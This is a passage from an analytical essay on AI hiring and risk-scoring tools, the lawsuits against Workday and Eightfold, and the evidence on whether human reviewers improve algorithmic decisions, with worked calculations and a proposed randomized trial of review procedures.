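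On 10 November Workday opposed this request and asked the judge to break up the age group as well. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argued that the proposed classes could include millions of people, that two different companies built the tools, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the members of the age group. The judge had not ruled on either request when Bot Mutiny published its report on 12 November. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates or whether it penalises gaps.

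### The case against Eightfold

Two applicants sued Eightfold AI in a California court on 20 January 2026. According to National Law Review, they allege that the company gathers social media profiles, location data and tracking data from people's devices, and uses them to score an applicant's "likelihood of success". In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs writes that Eightfold's profiles describe traits such as teamwork or introversion and predict a person's future jobs. The company denies collecting data from social media and says it uses only what applicants submit and employers provide.

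The legal question is whether such a score is a consumer report, like a credit report. If it is, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires employers to tell applicants about the report, get their permission, and let them see and dispute it before rejecting them because of it. According to National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026), the plaintiffs say that applicants often don't know Eightfold is involved and have no real chance to correct its output. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that such scores were probably consumer reports, but it withdrew the guidance under the Trump administration.

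The case remains undecided, and in October Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, described it as still testing this theory. A ruling for the plaintiffs would help an applicant whose profile contains an error, such as a job she never held. But it would not stop a company from inferring that she is introverted, and it is hard to see how she could disprove that.

### Testing each source of information

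An employer could find out which kinds of information are worth collecting by extending Aka and colleagues' method. Applicants who agreed to take part would send a résumé, write a sentence about any gap in it, complete an AI interview and give access to their public online profiles. The employer would then randomly choose which of these recruiters saw for each applicant. A year later, supervisors and colleagues who did not know what the recruiters had seen would assess the new employees' work. The employer would also have to hire some people the recruiters had turned down, because job performance can be observed only for people who are hired (the selective labels problem).

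Such a trial would need many more people than the 140 finalists in the earlier experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, the employer would need about 390 new employees in each group. A large call centre could manage that, but most employers would have to pool their results.

The employer would need a separate comparison to measure how many people the questions drive away. It could ask half of new applicants for only a résumé and the other half for a résumé and an interview, then compare how many suitable people it hired from each half. It could also ask former employers about a sample of the explanations for résumé gaps, to see how many were untrue.

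If the single sentence about the gap produced most of the improvement, the employer would have little reason to collect the rest of the information. If the online profiles improved predictions of supervisors' ratings but not of colleagues' ratings or the quality of the work, they would probably be helping the model predict supervisors' opinions rather than how well people do the job. If the profiles improved all three predictions, they would be informative, but applicants could still object to an employer looking at them.

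## Do reviewers supply what the record lacks?

Even when an employer adds information to the record, someone has to decide what it means for a particular applicant. Most laws and policies on automated decisions let a reviewer make the final decision, in the hope that she will notice what the system missed. Defenders of formulas expect reviewers to overturn more good recommendations than bad ones. Researchers have studied reviewers in hospitals, courts, hiring and child protection, and the results vary widely by setting.

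### How often must a reviewer be right?

Suppose a reviewer talks briefly to each of the 200 applicants with a gap in their résumés and guesses whether the applicant was caring for a relative or was dismissed for poor work. She is right with probability *a*, whatever the true reason, and accepts everyone she takes for a carer. She therefore accepts 120*a* of the 120 carers and 80(1 − *a*) of the 80 dismissed applicants. At the success rates used before (70% and 20%), 84*a* of those carers and 16(1 − *a*) of those dismissed applicants would succeed. The employer wants people with at least a 60% chance of success, so her choices meet its standard if

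[84*a* + 16(1 − *a*)] / [120*a* + 80(1 − *a*)] ≥ 0.6.

Multiplying out gives 68*a* + 16 ≥ 24*a* + 48, or 44*a* ≥ 32. Her guesses must be right at least 32/44 of the time, or about 73%. If she is right 70% of the time, only 59% of the people she accepts will succeed.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer helps if she is right more than half the time. But an employer with a 60% cutoff treats a failed hire as one and a half times as bad as a missed success. On that scale, rejecting everyone results in 100 penalty points, and using the reviewer results in 180 − 110*a*, where *a* is the share of cases she gets right. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time raises the total to 114, so the employer would do better without her, while one who is right 80% of the time lowers it to 92.

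The 73% also depends on her being equally accurate about both groups. A reviewer who believes every carer and half of the dismissed applicants is right about 160 of the 200 people, or 80%, but only 92 of the 160 people she accepts would succeed, or 57.5%. She would also need to be more accurate if carers were rarer, with 86% of her guesses right if there were 80 carers and 120 dismissed applicants.

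A good guess is still much less useful than knowing the reason. If the reviewer guesses the reason correctly 75% of the time, 61% of the people she accepts and 37% of those she rejects would succeed. Her guesses reduce the variance of the outcome by about 0.015, a quarter of the 0.06 reduction the employer would get from knowing why each applicant was out of work.

### Testing for knowledge outside the record

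An employer that never learns the true reasons can't calculate how often its reviewer guesses them correctly. Alur and colleagues devised a test that needs only the records, the human decisions and the outcomes. The analyst finds pairs of people with identical or nearly identical records, swaps the human decisions within each pair, and checks whether the number of errors goes up or down.

Suppose two applicants have the same résumé, and the reviewer accepts one and rejects the other. If the accepted applicant would succeed and the rejected one would fail, swapping the two decisions makes both wrong. A pair is uninformative if she treated both people alike or if both had the same outcome. If she went only by the résumé and her mood, swapping the decisions in the informative pairs should help about as often as it hurts. If swapping usually hurts, she must have known something that the résumés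 did not contain.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, the group from which they drew the sample described earlier. They formed 1,000 pairs in which both patients had identical values on all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, then swapped the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair. The swap didn't change the number of errors in 956 pairs, increased it in 42, and reduced it in two. Chance would produce such a split less than once in 1,000 times. The doctors were therefore using information outside those nine inputs.

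For example, a doctor might have asked whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not among the nine inputs. Some patients' medications are already on file, so a hospital could include them in a better formula. The test detects useful knowledge that a particular formula lacks, but it can't show that only a person could supply it.

These doctors did slightly better than the score at the same level of caution. They sent home about 1% of the patients who went on to need urgent treatment, return to hospital or die, and a rule that admits everyone with a score above zero would also send home about 1%. The doctors correctly sent home 24% of the patients who didn't need to stay, compared with 19% under the rule. Raising the rule's cutoff by one point would spare 33% of these patients a hospital stay, but also send home about 2% of those in danger. A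 rule that admits everyone with a score above 7 would make the correct decision for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, but it would send home 27% of those in danger.

The swap test needs close matches, which are hard to find when a record has hundreds of columns. It also doesn't identify where a human opinion is most useful. Alur and colleagues addressed both problems in a later paper by grouping patients whom no simple model could distinguish. Within each group, they checked whether the doctors' decisions still predicted patients' outcomes. If so, their method uses the doctor's decision to adjust the prediction for that group. Otherwise, it ignores the decision. In the emergency-room data, the method reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups.

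They prove that the adjustment lowers the average squared error within a group by at least four times the squared covariance between the human judgement and the outcome, apart from a small approximation error. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. For the reviewer who guesses correctly 75% of the time, the covariance is 0.06, so the guaranteed reduction is 4 × 0.06² = 0.0144, close to the figure of about 0.015 calculated above.

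### Do reviewers go along with the score?

A reviewer's knowledge doesn't help if she approves whatever the system recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight they call for. When the documents mention research on how people use algorithms, they usually warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

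Green distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. He cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers believed the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

A skilled reviewer prevents few mistakes if she reads few of the cases. A reviewer who guesses the reason for a gap correctly 80% of the time would reduce the employer's mistakes from 100 to about 71 if she considered every applicant. If she approved three-quarters of the rejections without reading them, the employer would still make about 93 mistakes.

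The largest recent field experiment found much less deference than Green's evidence would suggest. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which was run with the admissions office of a selective American university during the 2022 cycle. The researchers trained two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were otherwise built in the same way and were about equally accurate. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applications, and the researchers decided at random which one the admissions officers saw.

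Among applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one increased the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. The researchers conclude that arbitrary differences between models had little influence on who was admitted.

The data don't rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. Only about 4% of the people in this comparison were admitted, so 0.42 percentage points is roughly a tenth of their chance of admission. The confidence interval extends to about one point, or a quarter of that chance. The experiment also can't show why the officers responded so little. They may have largely ignored the score, or used it but discounted small differences. The experiment didn't test whether they noticed mistakes either, since neither score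 was the correct one.

Laboratory results are less favourable. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova let participants monitor and adjust recommendations in a prediction task. Lee and colleagues report that the monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

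The admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and years of experience, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. Wilson's participants were screening equally good résumés for employers they didn't work for, so they had little reason to reject the recommendation. These conditions probably explain some of the difference, although neither team varied them to find out. A temporary worker who is given a score and a résumé to check is more like Wilson's participants than like the admissions officers.

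### Do overrides improve decisions?

Many officials depart from recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts, most of it American. It concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often. The review found little evidence on when those overrides help.

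Extra information can mislead a judge, just as an unstructured interview can mislead an employer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may see informative things that nobody recorded, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse, but that she may also see a defendant's manner in court, which may reveal little about what he will do.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test improved hiring, as measured by how long new employees stayed. Managers could still hire someone with a worse result over someone with a better one. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average. Some of their exceptions may have been good, but the managers evidently made too many.

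*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines how well individual bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The paper offers suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. A court that gives all its judges the same freedom to override will therefore lose accuracy overall, even though a few judges use it well.

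Reviewers can also override recommendations differently for different groups. Lee and colleagues describe Alex Albright's study of a Kentucky reform that set a recommended bail decision according to a defendant's risk score. Judges overrode the recommendation to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from child protection. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied hotline workers who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A technical fault had made the tool show wrong scores for some families. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to Holstein and colleagues, the workers' use of other information mainly helped them avoid errors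 of omission, in which a child who needs help doesn't get an investigation.

Such a fault is relatively easy for reviewers to notice, because a worker who has read a family's history and heard the caller may see that the score can't be right. The study shows that experienced people can catch a system's mistakes about facts it was supposed to have, but it is weaker evidence that they can supply a fact the system was never designed to use.

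Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined the same tool in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. With the workers' decisions, they differed by 9 points. This reduction is the opposite of what Albright found in Kentucky. But a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the workers chose the right families, because that depends on how many children in each group were in danger.

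Reviewers sometimes override a score for reasons other than accuracy. Lee and colleagues cite work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on Virginia, where judges who were given risk scores for sentencing were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Young people do reoffend more, and the leniency made sentences less consistent with predicted risk. But a judge may think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime, and more accurate predictions wouldn't settle whether that is right.

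### Exceptions and empty beds

Whether someone benefits from discretion can also depend on factors unrelated to their case. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as a limited resource. A caseworker may have few places to offer, or a supervisor who will tolerate only so many exceptions, and so must decide whether to use an override now or save it for a more deserving case.

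Suppose an official has one override left and two days to use it. Each day, the usual rule has a 50% chance of making the right choice. When it doesn't, an override gains 5 points on average, so saving it for tomorrow is worth 2.5 points. If the gain is always between 4 and 6 points, she should use the override at the first opportunity. But suppose nine opportunities in ten are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 41. The average is still 5, but she should now pass up a 1-point opportunity on the first day, because saving the override is worth more. Officials who expect an occasional broken-leg case among many trivial ones have the same reason to save their overrides.

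The researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers, who had no algorithm, placed households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offers more support and has fewer places. To reconstruct the caseworkers' usual practice, the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to 34 facts about each household. They counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

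Caseworkers' overrides varied with the supply of places. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the usual pattern were 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, and 16% higher when about six more than usual had left the shelters. The odds of an override of any kind were also 24% higher on Mondays than later in the week.

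Pokharel and colleagues argue that these figures reflect more than the number of free beds, because they compared households that the usual practice would have placed in the same way. But a caseworker can't put a family in a full building, so a shortage of beds could still explain part of the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the Monday peak could come from difficult cases that had waited over the weekend, and their data don't show whether the overrides helped anybody. Even so, two similar households could receive different treatment because they arrived in different weeks. If an agency counts overrides as a sign of attention to individual circumstances, its count would partly reflect how many beds were free.

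### What makes a review useful

The bail judges who beat the algorithm, the emergency-room doctors and the hotline workers all had facts that the system lacked, or could check the facts it had used. Without such facts, a reviewer can only recombine the recorded ones, which is what formulas do best. HMRC's staff suspended each Child Benefit payment by hand but without checking payroll records, so their involvement protected nobody. In some jobs, people with access to such facts use them routinely. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, in which about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions seemed to draw on information the algorithm didn't have.

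A reviewer also needs to know what the system has already taken into account. Holstein and colleagues report that hotline workers were often unsure of this. Suppose an earlier report to the hotline doubles the odds that a family's child will be harmed, and the family's risk score of 20% already reflects that report. A worker who learns of the report but doesn't know the score includes it will double the odds again and arrive at 33%.

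Telling reviewers what information a model lacks had mixed results when the same researchers tested it. They asked 664 people to predict the prices of 24 houses with the help of a model. Participants could see eight facts about each house, but the model lacked three of them: the quality of the materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Some participants received no warning, some learned at the start which facts the model lacked, and others were also reminded with every house.

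In all three conditions, people's predictions were closer to the true price than the model's, by about $17,800 on average. The repeated reminders led experienced house-hunters to combine the model's estimate with the missing facts, whereas previously they had tended to set the model aside. But neither kind of notice made predictions significantly more accurate. The single notice at the start made less experienced people's predictions worse, perhaps because they knew something was missing but not how much to adjust for it.

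The experiment was easier than most real reviews. The missing facts were on the screen, participants had only eight facts to read, and they learned the true price of each of the first 12 houses right after predicting it. A reviewer of benefit claims usually has to find the missing fact herself and may never learn whether she was right. Many participants outperformed the model under the easier conditions, which suggests that working conditions explain much of reviewers' failure elsewhere.

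*Time* matters because a hurried guess can be worse than none. If a reviewer who only rereads the application identifies the reason for a gap 60% of the time, and one who telephones the applicant does so 80% of the time, the employer with a 60% cutoff should pay for the calls or drop the review, because rereading alone would leave it worse off than no review. *Authority* matters too, and European regulators insist that a reviewer must be able to change the decision. But the hiring managers and most of the bail judges had that authority and made things worse by using it.

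*Feedback* is the hardest condition to meet, because it usually covers only some of a reviewer's mistakes. The reviewer who guesses correctly 75% of the time accepts 110 applicants, and her employer later sees 43 of them fail. She also rejects 33 people who would have succeeded, but nobody finds out that they would have. A reviewer who learns only from the failures she sees will become stricter, even if she was already rejecting too many good applicants. A bail judge likewise hears about the defendant who commits a crime after release, but not about the one in jail who would not have committed one.

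### The wrong yardstick

Many of these studies judged reviewers by the same kind of proxy that the systems predict. When a doctor admitted a frail patient because the patient lived alone, the emergency-room study counted the admission as an error if the patient recovered without urgent treatment. A hiring manager who chose an excellent worker also scored badly if the worker left after a few months, because the measure was length of service. Critics of measurement can therefore say that reviewers were marked down for pursuing the goal that the proxy stands in for.

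This defence goes only so far, because random errors in the proxy make good and bad reviewers look more alike but can't make a good reviewer look worse than chance. Suppose 60 of a reviewer's 100 overrides are right about the target, and the proxy matches the target in 70% of cases, with its errors falling at random. Judged by the proxy, 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3 = 54 of her overrides would look right. If only 40 were right about the target, 46 would look right.

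A reviewer who is right will look mistaken only if the proxy is wrong in the cases where she disagrees with the formula, and wrong in the formula's favour. This is quite possible when developers trained the formula on the same proxy. If supervisors underrate part-time staff, a formula trained on their ratings will too, and a reviewer who corrects it will seem mistaken each time new ratings come in. This defence of reviewers is much weaker for bail judges whose overrides were no better than random, unless someone can identify another goal the judges had and show that they achieved it.

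### A trial of reviewers

Green argues that agencies should have to produce evidence before they rely on human reviewers. Before using a system, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, show that its proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval. He fears that otherwise reviewers serve mainly to make a bad system look acceptable and to take the blame when it fails.

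A benefit that depends on living in the country would be a good subject for a trial, because investigators can eventually establish where almost anyone lives. That avoids the dispute over proxies. They can also investigate people whom the agency would have refused, which removes the problem of selective labels. The agency would assign flagged claims at random to four procedures:

| Procedure | Who gathers new facts | Who decides |
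|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | Nobody | Formula |
| Review of the file | Nobody | Reviewer |
| Review with a call | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Call with set questions | Clerk, who enters the answers | Formula |

The agency would record each decision but keep paying everyone until a separate team, unaware of the decision, had found out where the claimant lived. It would need about 290 claims for each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 20%.

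If reviewers who could call claimants made fewer errors than those who saw only the file, the likely reason would be the new facts they learned. If the formula did as well as the reviewers who called once a clerk had entered the claimants' answers, the agency would need people to ask questions but not to judge the replies, as defenders of formulas have long proposed. If those reviewers still did better, they would be contributing judgement as well as facts. If reviewers who saw only the file did no better than the formula, the agency could stop paying for that kind of review.

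The trial would provide less evidence about rare exceptions. Among 290 claims, a circumstance that affects one person in 100 would turn up about three times. To learn whether reviewers handle such cases well, the agency would have to keep the written reasons for overrides over several years and have investigators check them. The investigators would also need to check similar cases in which the reviewer followed the formula, because a reviewer who doesn't make an exception leaves no written reason.
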